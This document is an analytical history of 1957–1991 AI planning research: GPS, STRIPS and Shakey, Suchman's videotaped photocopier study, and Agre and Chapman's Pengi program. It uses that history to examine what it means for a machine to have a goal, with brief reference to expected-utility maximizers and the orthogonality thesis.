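# Situated action and behavior-based robotics as critiques of goal-maximizing agent models

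## The model of action the critics rejected (1957–1985)

Situated action and behavior-based robotics are two lines of research from the mid-1980s on how people and machines act competently. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, used the term "situated action" for action that people work out in the circumstances of the moment, with plans as one resource among others. Philip Agre and David Chapman, then students at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote programs based on similar ideas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots from many simple processes that link sensing to motion and run in parallel, without a central planner. All four objected to the planning model of action, in which an agent starts with a goal and a model of the world, computes a plan to reach the goal, and then executes it.

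The dispute still matters outside robotics because one well-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI assumes that an advanced system will maximize some objective, and that the objective could be almost anything. Such a system differs in several ways from the planning programs of the 1970s but shares one part with them. That part is easiest to see in the old programs because they were small enough to follow by hand.

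### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, partly to study problem solving itself and partly to simulate how people do it. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, selected a difference between them, and searched for an operator, or permitted step, that would reduce this difference. If the operator did not apply to the present state, reaching a state where it did became a subgoal, and GPS repeated the procedure on that subgoal.

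Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, works through a small logic exercise that turns "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the end of a GPS trace with the same target expression. By that stage R is already on the right, but the left half still has an "if ... then" where the goal has an "or". GPS considers one rule but drops the subgoal that the rule would require, because it is no easier than an existing subgoal. Another rule rewrites "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q". Only the order of the letters now differs, and a swapping rule makes the two expressions match.

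The program's core took up about 4,700 words of memory and contained no facts about logic. It handled "objects" and "operators" in the abstract. A separate part, which Newell calls the task environment, supplied the particular operators, the tests for differences and a table showing which operators are relevant to which differences. Newell had two task environments, one for logic and one for the missionaries-and-cannibals river-crossing puzzle. The generality in the program's name was real but limited, because the core could work on a new kind of problem only after a programmer had written a task environment for it.

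### A plan for Shakey

Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute applied this method to a physical robot, Shakey. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe it in the terms of the planning model, as a machine that perceived its world, planned how to achieve a goal, and acted to carry out the plan. Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch sensors, a range-finder and a television camera. The camera shook when the cart moved, which gave the robot its name. The robot rolled between rooms and pushed large boxes.

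The planning program was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) first described the design in *STRIPS*, calling it a combination of GPS and formal theorem proving. A world model in STRIPS is a set of statements in formal logic, such as "the robot is in room R1". The theorem prover determines whether another statement follows from these, and means-ends analysis chooses which actions to consider.

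Each operator has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can act, and two lists of effects. The delete list names the statements that the action makes false or doubtful, and the add list names the statements it makes true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give an example with two operators:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
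| Go through door *d* from room *x* to room *y* | Robot in *x*; *d* connects *x* and *y* | Robot's old location | Robot in *y* |
| Push object *b* through door *d* from *x* to *y* | Robot and *b* both in *x*; *d* connects *x* and *y* | Old locations of robot and *b* | Robot in *y*; *b* in *y* |

The robot is in room R1. Box 1 is in room R2, and door D1 connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1.

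STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the initial model and fails. The proof could continue if the model contained "Box 1 is in R1", and the push operator has a statement of that form on its add list. STRIPS therefore takes that operator's precondition as its subgoal. The robot and box must be in the same room, and that room must have a door to R1. Since the box is in R2, the missing statement is "the robot is in R2". The operator for going through a door can add that statement, and its precondition already holds. STRIPS now applies the operators to the model, while the robot stays where it is. It changes the robot's location to R2, finds that the push is now possible, changes both locations to R1, and proves the goal. The finished plan is to go through D1 into R2, then push Box 1 through D1 into R1.

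The lists were a way around the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. STRIPS treats whatever an operator does not mention as unchanged. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), its two designers, Fikes and Nilsson, list the program's other assumptions: only one action happens at a time, actions are effectively instantaneous, and nothing changes except as a result of the planned actions.

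The state of Shakey's rooms after an action often differed from the one in the plan, so the team added a program called PLANEX to supervise execution. For each point in the plan, the system worked out the minimum that had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. After every action, PLANEX checked these conditions in reverse order, starting from the end of the plan. In the box example, if somebody carries Box 1 into R1 while the robot is on its way, the goal condition is already true and the robot stops. If the robot has failed to get through the door, the condition for pushing is false but the condition for the whole plan still holds, so it tries the door again. If somebody has moved the box to a third room, none of the conditions holds, and control returns to STRIPS for a new plan.

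### What the planning model claims

A similar idea had already entered psychology. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram defined a Plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of its operations, and likened it to a computer program. "Hierarchical" means that a step may itself contain steps. Shakey's plans had this structure, calling on routines such as "push" or "go to", which called on simpler commands such as "roll" and "tilt".

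Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, trace the word "execution" in AI research mainly to that book, and they think the word did harm, because it made using a plan look as mechanical as running a program. In their summary of the model, the planner is smart and the executive is dumb: the executive carries out the plan to the letter, and if it gets into trouble it gives up and returns control to the planner. (They also complain that colleagues had begun to stretch "planning" to cover any sensible action.)

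This account of STRIPS is mostly right but slightly unfair to PLANEX, which could skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed, without replanning. It could also change the objects in a plan. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that plans to push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX substitutes the second box and continues. But it could make only the adjustments that the statements in the plan allowed, so it could not use an opportunity that nobody had expressed in the robot's vocabulary of rooms, doors and boxes.

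Not all the researchers under criticism accepted the model as a description of their views. Simon, who had helped create GPS, replied to the critics with Vera in *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon 1993), which treats planning over a stored representation of the world as one way to produce action. They write that people and programs frequently act without planning, and that the stored picture of a real scene will be highly incomplete and perhaps wrong. Because this reply came after the criticism, it is weak evidence of what researchers assumed in 1975. But it does mean that refuting STRIPS would not refute every theory in which minds work with symbols.

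### The goal as a replaceable part

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, tested the program on three tasks in a corridor with four rooms. They kept the initial world model and the operators the same throughout and changed only the goal formula:

- With the goal "the light switch is on", STRIPS produced six steps, in which the robot fetches a box and stands on it to reach the switch.
- With the goal "the three boxes are next to each other", it produced four steps.
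- With the goal "the robot is at location *f*", a spot in another room, it produced five.

The search procedure takes the goal as a separate input and works for any formula it receives, whether that formula describes a lit room or boxes gathered together.

An objective-maximizer has the same joint in it. This is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value under one fixed objective. Decision theorists write the objective as a utility function *U*, which gives every possible outcome *o* a number, and they define the expected utility of an action *a* as

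EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action. The agent computes or approximates this sum for each action open to it, or at any rate behaves as if it did, and takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose a robot can push a box slowly, with a 90% chance of delivering it, or quickly, with a 60% chance. If a delivered box is worth 10 and an undelivered one 0, the slow push has an expected utility of 9 and the fast push 6, so a robot that maximizes expected utility pushes slowly. If the two values are swapped, the slow push has an expected utility of 1 and the fast push 4, so the robot pushes quickly, even though its beliefs about the world and its rule for choosing have not changed.

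The resemblance to STRIPS is limited. A STRIPS goal is either true or false, and any plan that makes it true is acceptable. In the plan for the light switch, the robot climbs onto the box, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch and climbs on again. Fikes and Nilsson call the solution "interesting but non-optimal". A maximizer whose utility function penalized climbing at all would have rejected it. A planner also finishes once its goal is true, whereas a utility function may always rank some further outcome higher.

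Another difference is that the planning model describes what happens inside the agent before it acts, whereas the expected utility formula constrains only which action it takes. A machine could satisfy the formula by searching through plans, looking up answers in a table, or relying on reflexes that happen to suit its surroundings. Evidence that a robot can work without a planner therefore does not settle whether its behavior maximizes something.

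The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated the separation between goal and machinery as a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake.

STRIPS implements the separation on a very small scale, and even there the choice of goals was limited. The program could accept any goal that its predicates could express, which covered locations, switches, and which things were next to each other. For a goal about whether the people in the office were comfortable, someone would first have had to add new predicates and operators that affect those predicates. Engineers also built the separation into STRIPS on purpose, so the example doesn't show whether a system that gets its competence in some other way has a comparable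 separation.

### Three places a purpose can sit

"This machine has a goal" can mean at least three things, and much of the later argument depends on which meaning a writer intends. The example of a thermostat is enough to distinguish these meanings.

The crudest kind of thermostat is a strip of two metals that bends as it cools until it touches a contact and switches on the heating. Someone who watches it for a week can say that it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees, and can use that description to predict its behavior well. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is an as-if goal, meaning an outcome that an observer can say a system pursues, judging by its behavior, whether or not anything inside the system describes that outcome. The strip contains no such description.

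A digital thermostat may behave identically, but it stores the number 20 in memory and compares each reading with it. The stored number is a very simple example of an explicit goal, a description of a wanted outcome that a system stores and consults when it chooses what to do. Changing the number changes the thermostat's behavior without altering the rest of the device.

The person who designed or installed the thermostat also has a purpose, perhaps a warm room or a low fuel bill. The thermostat can fail to serve that purpose even when its stored number is unchanged and an observer correctly describes the goal it pursues. If an electrician mounts it just above a radiator, for example, it will hold the air around itself at 20 degrees while people at the far end of the room are cold.

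Agre (1997) recalls that AI's founders drew inspiration from wartime devices for aiming guns, because a tracking device "could be said to pursue goals and anticipate the future". He is also wary of programmers who name a piece of data GOAL, since its relation to the word's ordinary meaning is "suggestive at best". The name alone does not show that the system has a goal. A better test is whether the system consults the data when it selects actions, so that replacing the data redirects its behavior, and the goal formula in STRIPS passes this test.

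Shakey's lower levels are a less clear case. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints a comparison of the robot's built-in routines, such as "push", with the instinctive abilities of animals. Programmers built sensing and error correction into each routine so that it could continue when something went slightly wrong. An observer would readily say that such a routine had a purpose, and its programmers had one in mind, but the routine could work without that purpose being stated as a goal in STRIPS.

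The designers of the whole robot wrote in their 1966 project report that they aimed to develop techniques that would let an automaton function independently in realistic environments. The formula in the computer could specify that a box be in room R1, and a visitor could watch the robot go and get one, even if nobody at the institute wanted the box moved.

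## Suchman's study of people using a photocopier (1985–1987)

In the early 1980s, Xerox guided people through jobs on an office photocopier with the same kind of plan that Shakey's planner had produced for a robot. Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's Palo Alto Research Center, videotaped people trying to follow the plan. Her doctoral thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), uses these tapes to examine how well the planning model fits human action. A book version followed in 1987. She thanks several colleagues for discussions, including Richard Fikes, one of the two designers of STRIPS.

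The study began after customers complained that the copier was "too complicated". This puzzled its designers, since even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users work from the written instructions. They were visibly confused, and she was too, so she concluded that she would need video to understand why. For the main study, the copier had a computerized "expert help system" that displayed instructions on a screen a few at a time as the user worked.

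### How the help system followed a job

The copier took originals in two ways. A document handler on top fed loose sheets automatically. To copy a book or journal, the user raised the handler, laid the open pages on the glass underneath, and slid a small cover across them. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, so someone who wanted five two-sided copies of a journal article had to copy the article once, page by page, and then put that copy into the handler to make the five.

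Users began by filling in a form on the screen, indicating whether the document was bound, how many copies they wanted, and whether to copy onto both sides of the paper. The program stored the answers as a job description and used it to select a plan, which was a fixed list of steps. This description was an explicit goal, since the program used it to select instructions, and changing an answer could change which instructions the user got.

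The program could track the user's progress only through the selections made on the screen and a few sensors in the copier. Each step had requirements. For example, the handler had to be up, the small cover closed, and the copier set and ready before the instruction to press Start could appear. After every change in the copier's state, the program began at the last step of the plan and worked backward until it found an unmet requirement, then displayed the instruction for meeting it. PLANEX had checked Shakey's plans in much the same order.

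The method could work well. One pair of users found that their journal was larger than standard paper, so they returned to the form and asked for a reduction. The journal was still on the glass under the closed cover. The program skipped the instructions for placing it there and told them to press Start, as a helpful person would have done, although the machine had no sensor to detect whether a journal was on the glass.

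Later the same pair finished their master copy, made two-sided copies from it, and found the pages in the wrong order. When they tried again, they still thought of the job as copying a bound document, so they left that answer on the form unchanged, and the program sent them back to the start of the master copy. One of them tried to trick it by opening and closing a part of the copier ("Maybe it'll think we're done"). Suchman notes that this would have worked if the user had moved the small cover, whose position the program was checking. The pair finally changed the answer to "not bound" and could continue.

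### What the machine could detect

All the people on the tapes were using the help system for the first time. Suchman chose beginners because the designers intended the system to explain itself, and because a beginner's trouble exposes work that a practised user does without noticing. She encouraged people to work in pairs, and some did. Two people operating a photocopier together tell each other what they think is going on, so the tapes recorded their reasoning without anyone having to ask for it.

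Suchman picked tasks that had given new users trouble in real offices, then left the participants on their own. She called this "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". She had no comparison group and did not decide in advance which categories of behavior to count, because she thought that would prejudge what an action was.

Her transcripts have four columns. One contains what users said, looked at and pointed to, none of which reached the machine. Beside it are the few actions that the machine could detect, followed by what it did or displayed in response. The last column gives the designers' rationale for that response. The middle columns thus contain everything that passed between person and machine, while the outer ones show how each side's interpretation could differ. Here is one episode, condensed, in which two people want four copies of a loose document of several pages:

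| Users' actions the machine could not detect | Users' actions it could detect | What the machine did or displayed | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| | One page goes into the handler | Instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| One user looks for the Start button; her partner finds it on the screen | She selects Start | Four copies, then an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
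| She asks whether it made four of the first page, and looks at the screen | She takes the page out | Instruction to remove the copies | Only the copies are left |
| She holds the next page over the handler and asks whether to put it in yet | She puts the page in | Instruction to remove the originals | There is a document in the handler |

Suchman calls this kind of trouble a garden path. A user makes a mistake that happens to satisfy the program's requirement, so the next instruction appears, as if the user had done the step correctly. The instruction to put in all the originals at once had appeared on an earlier display, but the pair show no sign of having read it, probably because they were used to copiers that took one page at a time and believed they already knew what to do.

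The sensor gave the same reading for one page in the handler as for three. "Start" could mean "copy page one" or "copy the document", and the notice that the copies were ready fit both meanings. The user's question about "four of the first" would have alerted any bystander who knew the copier, but it is in the column the machine had no access to. By the last row, she was waiting for the copier to accept page two, and the program could not continue until the handler was empty.

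An observer who saw only the detectable actions would have attributed to this user the as-if goal of making four copies of a one-page document. That goal was reasonable and fit everything she did until the second page went in, but it was wrong.

A false alarm is nearly the reverse. The user does the right thing but finds evidence of a mistake. Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They copied the first page, and one sheet came out. This was correct because they were making the master copy, but one of them objected that they should have had five. The screen showed the next instruction, which was to slide back the cover and remove the original. They asked each other what to do and studied the display for a long time, but it offered no remedy because the program had not registered a fault.

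The designers had foreseen this confusion. A display at the beginning explained that the job needed a master copy first, but this pair evidently did not take this in. After finishing the master copy, they waited 11 seconds for the other four copies to emerge, then decided they would have to go through the whole procedure five times. They only needed to follow the last instruction on the screen, which was to lower the handler. Suchman suggests that they took this step for tidying up at the end of a job, like putting away the bowls after baking a cake.

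### How users made sense of the display

Much of this trouble came from habits that work well in conversation. Users took a new instruction to mean their last action had been correct. If nothing happened, they concluded they had left something out. When an instruction reappeared, they took it either as a request to repeat the step or as a hint they had done it badly.

The copier sometimes repeated an instruction because the user had undone a step, a reason for repetition that has no equivalent in conversation. Several users mistook the whole hinged apparatus for the small cover inside it and closed the apparatus, so the screen returned to the instruction for opening it. One pair took the old instruction for a new one and carried on. Another user, stuck in the same loop, noticed that the instruction mentioned placing the document on the glass and inferred that she had placed hers wrongly,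 an inference no sensor could have detected.

Suchman compares such reasoning with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose.

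Garfinkel's branch of sociology, ethnomethodology, studies the everyday methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another. Earlier sociologists had often explained social order by rules and norms that people already shared. Ethnomethodologists replied that a rule never determines how it should be applied, so people have to work out together what it requires on each occasion. Suchman took her account of what a plan is from this tradition.

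### Plans as resources

On the planning model, a plan produces the action. The help system's designers relied on a version of this idea when they assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan behind them. Suchman argues that a plan is one of the things people use to work out what to do. They may sketch a course of action before they begin, return to it when something goes wrong, and afterward use it to explain what they did, leaving out most of the adjustments they made along the way.

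Suchman borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man goes shopping with a list from his wife. The list specifies what should end up in the cart, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between brands. The copier's instructions also left details for the user to work out. One instruction was to center the original over the "registration guide", and the user had to look at the glass and decide that the guide must be "this line thingy here".

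Suchman argues that such vagueness makes plans useful, since nobody can know the details of a situation before being in it. Planning researchers tended to treat it as a defect that more detail would repair. In the 1987 book she compares plans to maps, writing that it would be absurd to claim that a map controlled the traveler's movements, and equally wrong to think that plans control actions (quoted in Svein 2023, *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*).

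The book also gives the example of running rapids in a canoe. A canoeist may well stop above the rapids to plan a route down between the rocks, but once in the water she relies on bodily skill to respond to each current as it comes. According to a passage reproduced in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, the plan's purpose is "to orient you" so that you reach the best position for using those skills.

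The canoeing example is a good one, partly because it shows that a plan can affect the outcome without specifying the strokes. A canoeist who chooses the wrong side of a rock may end up somewhere that no amount of skill will get her out of. How tightly a plan constrains the actions that follow has to be determined case by case, as it does for the plans that language-model agents now write before acting.

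Suchman's thesis opens by contrasting two ways of navigating at sea. She takes the contrast from the anthropologist Gerald Berreman's summary of an article by Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he must change the plan before he can respond. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off toward an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course.

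Suchman claims that all action, "however planned or unplanned", is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, because the European navigator also has to steer according to the conditions he actually meets. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since it contrasts two general, second-hand descriptions and doesn't examine any particular voyage. It works better as an explanation of what she means.

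### From one copier to human action

Suchman concludes that the help system's problems came from substituting plans for actions, and a description of the situation for the situation itself. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, describes two ways to interpret such a failure. Perhaps the machine lacked computing power and a later one will succeed, or perhaps its designers relied on a flawed idea of people.

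The copier study does not separate these explanations very well, because the help system had both a rigid plan and very little information about its user. With the same plan and a sheet counter, it might have avoided the garden path, since the count could have triggered a question about whether this was the whole document. Suchman considers such a test and replies that it would only substitute for what an observer learns by listening, and that some versions of the problem would be easier to test for than others. Her reply seems right, but it also implies that the designers could have repaired this failure without giving up the planning model. The false alarm would have been harder to repair, because they had already supplied the missing explanation. To detect that the explanation had failed, the system would have needed access to some of what the users were saying.

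A more serious gap is that the tapes do not rule out the users having plans of their own. They show only that the designers' plan did not describe what the users were doing. The user on the garden path was so sure of the next step that she had the second page ready before any instruction appeared, and the natural explanation is that she was following a plan to copy one page at a time. Suchman understood the episode by working out what the user was trying to do. A defender of the planning model could call this plan recognition, done by a human observer with much better evidence than the copier had.

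Suchman calls her investigation "admittedly and unabashedly interested" and writes that she was already committed to the alternative account. Her subjects were beginners and the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so her method was well suited to discovering kinds of breakdown but not to estimating how often they occur.

So the general claim has to rest mainly on the arguments from ethnomethodology. The best of them comes from another of Garfinkel's exercises, in which he asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The more precision he demanded, the more the students had to explain, because each explanation relied on further things left unsaid. Eventually they gave up and complained that the task was impossible. If instructions are like this too, a designer can't add enough detail to guarantee how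 people will interpret them.

I find it plausible that no set of instructions can be complete in this sense, but a machine may not need a complete set. The copier handled the oversized journal correctly even though all it detected was a closed cover. Still, the argument gives us reason to expect that better sensors and longer plans would make misunderstandings rarer without eliminating them.

### What she does not deny

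People do plan in Suchman's account. The 1985 text describes plans as part of practical activity, and the example of the canoeist depends on their being useful. Many readers nevertheless took "situated" to mean "unplanned". *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) reprints the original text and adds new chapters, one of which draws on a 1993 journal issue about the dispute in which Vera and Simon replied to her. Suchman clarifies that planning is itself a situated activity. People make plans in particular circumstances and for particular uses, and the open question is how those plans then affect what they do.

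The second edition also shifts from debating the status of human-like machines to examining how people and machines come to count as similar or different in practice, according to the summary in Just Tech's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*.

Suchman also accepts that people have purposes. The Trukese navigator has an objective throughout the voyage, and he can point to it. The pair with the false alarm knew they wanted five copies, and noticed a discrepancy only because they compared the output with that number. Suchman treats this as typical of purposeful action, in which people judge how things are going against the outcome they expect. She objects to the idea that the purpose and a plan together determine the course of the action.

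Suchman also makes a stronger claim about goals: people often do not know in advance what they want to bring about, and they identify a state of affairs as what they were aiming at all along only after they come upon it and like it. If she is right, people do not always have a goal before they act, whereas STRIPS was given one as input. The copier study could not test this claim because she gave the participants their tasks.

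The closest thing to it on the tapes is the pair who had finished their master copy and left "bound document" on the form. Their overall purpose had not changed since they filled it in, but they were now copying from loose sheets. Their description of what they wanted had been accurate while they were making the master copy, but now it led the machine to select the wrong plan.

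## Agre and Chapman's program that plays without planning (1985–1991)

Philip Agre came to doubt the planning model partly by paying attention to how he washed the dishes. As a graduate student, he wanted examples of real-life planning, so for a couple of years he wrote down episodes from his day in as much detail as he could remember. Agre (1997) recalls one in which silverware slipped into the garbage disposal. He called small recurring troubles like this "hassles". After writing up one hassle, he would start noticing similar ones in other chores, and watching his routines changed them a little.

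Agre developed the method with Chapman. In *The Structures of Everyday Life* (1985), he presents it as a way to ground theories of the mind in observation, using vocabulary from computing. Agre's memories of his own chores are weak evidence about people in general, but they gave him an idea he could try out in programs.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) argues that everyday activity is almost entirely routine and also improvised. A person washing dishes goes through much the same motions every evening. On the planning model, a stored description of those motions explains the regularity. Agre thinks people continually decide afresh what to do, and usually reach the same answer as yesterday because the sink, the plates and their habits have hardly changed. He credits Suchman with introducing him to the "intellectual cultures within which I first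 believed what I heard myself saying".

### Running arguments

Agre's first program was an attempt to reduce the computation that deciding afresh at every moment seems to require. It acted in a simple simulated world, using some rules to propose actions and others to raise considerations against them. He called the process a running argument because the program kept weighing these considerations and could withdraw a conclusion when the situation changed.

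The program also recorded the reasons for each new conclusion, a technique called dependency maintenance. Suppose it has concluded that a wet plate should go in the rack because the rack has room. The program can reuse that conclusion while the rack has room, and when the rack fills up, it can use the record to find which conclusions to reconsider. Since most moments resemble the one before, most of the reasoning still holds. Agre contrasts this with the executive of a planning system, which in his view has little information about why the planner chose each step. That is less true of PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's plans, because it stored the conditions on which the remaining steps depended.

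### The game and the machinery

The second program, Pengi, plays a video game called Pengo. Chapman wrote the program and chose the game. Agre took some time to accept a violent game as a model of ordinary life, which he considered fundamentally benign ("Your breakfast is not out to kill you"). But they could not build an adequate simulator of making breakfast, and Pengo at least requires a player to pursue something while circumstances keep changing. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) describe the result as "complex, apparently planful activity" that needs no explicit model of the world.

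The player steers a penguin around a board scattered with ice cubes. Bees drift toward the penguin, changing direction at random every few seconds, and sting it to death if they get close enough. The penguin and the bees can both kick an ice cube, which then slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The cube stops if it hits another cube. The bees kick a cube at the penguin when they happen to be in position, but they do not try to get into position.

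Pengi has a visual system, a central system, and a simple motor system that sends the game three bits for the joystick and the kick button. The central system is combinational logic, a network of logic gates whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. The network has no memory, so it can't store a plan, a map of the board, or a record of what it was doing. Only results from the visual system remain available, for one extra tick of the clock.

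The visual system has about twenty operations, adapted from Shimon Ullman's theory of human vision. One finds an object of a given type. Others test whether two objects are lined up, whether the space between them is empty, or whether one is moving toward the other. Most of these operations work on Pengi's six markers. Each marker is placed on a spot in the image, and if the object there moves, the marker moves with it.

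Pengi's vision was entirely simulated: the program looked up the positions of the bees and cubes in the game's own data and calculated what each visual operation would have returned, rather than analyzing an image. It therefore gives no evidence that a machine could obtain the same information from a camera. Agre acknowledges this and adds that the choice of operations was partly arbitrary because research on human vision did not settle which ones to use.

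### From a marker to a kick

On an example board, the penguin is at the lower left, an ice cube is above it and to the right, and a bee is farther right in the same row as the cube.

Marker 0 stays on the penguin from the start of the game. Marker 2 jumps between nearby moving objects. When it lands on a bee closer to the penguin than the one under marker 1, marker 1 moves to that bee. Marker 1 is therefore nearly always on the bee that Pengi is attacking or running away from.

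Marker 3 tries the nearby ice cubes one after another. For each cube, a few gates work out whether it would make a good projectile. In the simplified form that Agre gives in his text, the rule is:

usable = path to bee clear AND NOT cube moving AND NOT (bee closer to cube than penguin is AND bee heading for cube)

The last part is a precaution, because a bee that reached the cube first could kick it at the penguin. Once marker 3 is on a usable cube, three more circuits come into play:

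| Action the circuit proposes | Condition |
|---|---|
| Move to line up with the cube | The penguin is not lined up with it |
| Run toward the cube | The penguin is lined up with it |
| Kick | The penguin is next to the cube |

The penguin moves up until it is level with the cube, then right until it is beside the cube, and kicks. When the penguin draws level, the condition for moving up becomes false and the condition for moving right becomes true, so the actions happen in order even though no part of the circuit represents that order. Pengi keeps checking the cube and the bee throughout, and the attack stops if the bee flies out of line. If a more dangerous bee appears and marker 1 jumps to it, the same circuits apply to that bee, and Pengi may return to the first attack later if it still looks like a good move.

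Two circuits can propose incompatible actions, and Agre and Chapman settled such conflicts with the scheme from the running-argument program. One circuit proposes an action, another may object to it, and the action goes ahead if no objection stands. The programmer decides in advance which actions count as objections to which others. For example, Pengi uses the same operation to find the penguin at the start and to find bees afterward, so the proposal to find the penguin suppresses the proposal to find a bee.

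The hardest conflicts were over the visual operations. Pengi might have to check at the same moment whether a bee is close to an obstacle and whether the penguin is close to a cube, and both checks use the operation that compares distances. Scanning for dangerous bees can wait a tick or two, but not much longer. Sometimes the programmers gave Pengi a second copy of an operation so that it didn't have to be shared. Agre admits that one of these copies exists because they "didn't have the patience" to work out how to share the original.

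### The trick with two cubes

Often no cube is in line with a bee. Pengi can then kick one cube against another so that the first stops in line with the bee, walk around behind the first cube, and kick it again. A planner could produce the same behavior from a four-step plan: go to the cube, kick it, go to its other side, kick it. The planner's executive would make the last kick because it had reached step four, whereas Pengi would make it because a cube is lined up with a bee and the path is clear. Pengi would do the same if a bee had kicked the cube there by accident.

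PLANEX could also take advantage of a lucky accident that made a later step of the plan possible. Agre objects that such monitoring can detect when a plan is failing but not when a different plan would be better. Pengi, by contrast, regularly drops what it is doing for a better opportunity.

Agre compares Pengi's method to the means-ends analysis of GPS. Both programs reduce differences, but Pengi does so by acting in the game, where it cannot undo a kick, while GPS worked in its own memory and could go back when a line of search failed.

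The first kick needs some foresight, since it kills nothing. Pengi gets this foresight partly from its visual operations, which can start from a cube, follow the empty space in one direction, and place a marker on the first object in the way, where the cube would stop. For this reason Agre and Chapman object to a description of their theory as action "with no anticipation of the future". The rest of the foresight comes from the programmers, who knew the trick, which Pengi could not have discovered, and wired Pengi to respond to the arrangement of cubes that makes it possible.

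### How well it played

The central system has several hundred gates, most of which the programmers specified one by one. Agre reports that Pengi plays "a pretty decent game", a little better than his own, and sometimes wins. Chapman was an expert player, but he used tactics that neither man could describe well enough to build in. Pengi sometimes combined its routines in useful ways that they had not anticipated. It also "regularly does silly things" in situations they had not yet wired it to handle.

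Agre recognized one of the program's weaknesses from his own games. When the action is fast, the marker it uses to look for new threats doesn't get to every bee, and one can reach the penguin unnoticed.

These reports include no win rate, and no planner played the same game for comparison. They do show that a few hundred gates and some well-chosen visual operations are enough for flexible play that looks purposeful, at least in a game where the whole board is visible and the rules never change. They do not show whether the approach could scale, which the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg soon disputed on grounds of size. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*.

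### Naming things by their part in the activity

Pengi's circuits represent objects by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing, as in *the-bee-I-am-attacking* and *the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking*. Agre calls this deictic representation. The phrases are only labels for human readers and do not appear in Pengi itself. A bee counts as *the-bee-I-am-attacking* because marker 1 is on it and the circuits for attacking respond to marker 1. A conventional design would instead maintain a model of the board in which every object had its own symbol, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61.

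Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, compare the two kinds of representation. A conventional one records that "block-213" is at certain coordinates and next to "bee-23", while a deictic one refers to the-block-I'm-pushing. The choice affects how much computation it takes to apply a rule. A rule about named objects needs variables, such as "for any bee *b* and any cube *c*, if *c* is in line with *b* and the path is clear, then *c* is a possible projectile." The program has to find values of *b* and *c* that fit, and with 5 bees and 40 cubes there are 5 × 40 = 200 pairs to consider. The trick with two cubes raises this to 5 × 40 × 39 = 7,800 combinations.

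Pengi needs only one circuit for each rule, whose inputs come from whichever bee and cube the markers are on. Pengi still has to search, because the markers must visit the candidates one at a time, but it spreads the search over many ticks of the clock and can act before finishing it. One drawback is that a bee can approach unnoticed.

Deictic representation also generalizes without any extra mechanism. An agent that has learned what to do when the-cup-I-am-drinking-from is empty can apply this to whatever cup it is drinking from, without having to notice that today's cup is a different object from yesterday's. Agre gives an example of how the same feature can mislead people. He was reading a newspaper outdoors when a breeze caught it, so he put his coffee mug on the paper. When he later picked up the mug to take a sip, the paper began to blow away. He had not connected the-cup-I-am-drinking-from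 with the thing holding down his newspaper, although the mug was both.

Pengi would also have trouble with a bee that was dangerous in a way that didn't show. Agre replies that people are no better at this, as anyone can find by trying to follow one of several identical monsters in a video game. In ordinary life, people mark such an object or keep it in a special place. The reply is convincing for bees and cups but less so when the things to be tracked are people. Agre grants that an agent sometimes needs proper names, which he would leave to language.

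### Where the purpose enters

The statements in STRIPS about rooms, doors and boxes could serve any goal expressible in those terms. Pengi's categories are much less neutral, because Agre and Chapman chose ones that were useful for killing bees and staying alive. The board contains cubes, for example, but a cube is a projectile only for a player who means to kick it at something. The player's purpose therefore shapes what Pengi registers, before any circuit proposes a move.

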